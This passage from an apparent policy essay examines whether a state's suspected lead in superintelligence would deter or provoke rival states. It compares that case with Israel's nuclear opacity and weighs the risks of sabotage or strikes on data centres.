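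None of this resembles the 1969 understanding, in which Nixon helped Israel keep its capability while hiding it. The Trump administration is trying to keep China from catching up, and it is open about the US lead. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump claimed that his country led the world in superintelligence, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed any global regulation that could constrain the technology.

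A modest tacit bargain is still possible. The leader could avoid boasting and not start a recursion, the rival could limit itself to spying, and neither would have to admit anything. But the rival would need some way to see that no recursion had begun. Egypt never needed an equivalent check on Israel, because Israel's bombs could not suddenly become a thousand times more powerful.

### When a suspected lead would deter, and when it would provoke

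The stronger a state's AI seems to a rival, the more harm the rival expects both from attacking the state and from leaving it alone. Whether a suspected lead deters or provokes the rival therefore depends largely on whether the rival can stay safe by keeping the peace.

A suspected lead would probably deter an attack if:

- the leader can already use the capability, and an attack on its data centres would not destroy it;
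- the rival has seen enough, perhaps from released models, to picture the harm;
- the leader would plausibly respond in this way to that particular attack;
- the rival expects to keep its independence if it does not attack, because it has secure nuclear forces or is only slightly behind.

For a nuclear power, the added protection would mostly be against cyberattacks and other limited attacks, since its nuclear weapons already deter larger ones.

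The same suspicion would probably provoke an attack if the rival thought that the leader was close to a decisive advantage and would soon be impossible to stop. Cheap and deniable sabotage would then be the likeliest response. Missile strikes would become a serious danger if sabotage no longer worked and the rival thought its survival was at stake. Silence helps the leader by making the rival less sure that a project exists, but it also prevents the leader from showing that a project is harmless. In the example above, a rival that feared for its independence would turn to sabotage at a suspicion of only 2.5 per cent, and no government that runs the world's largest data centres could keep suspicion that low by refusing to comment.
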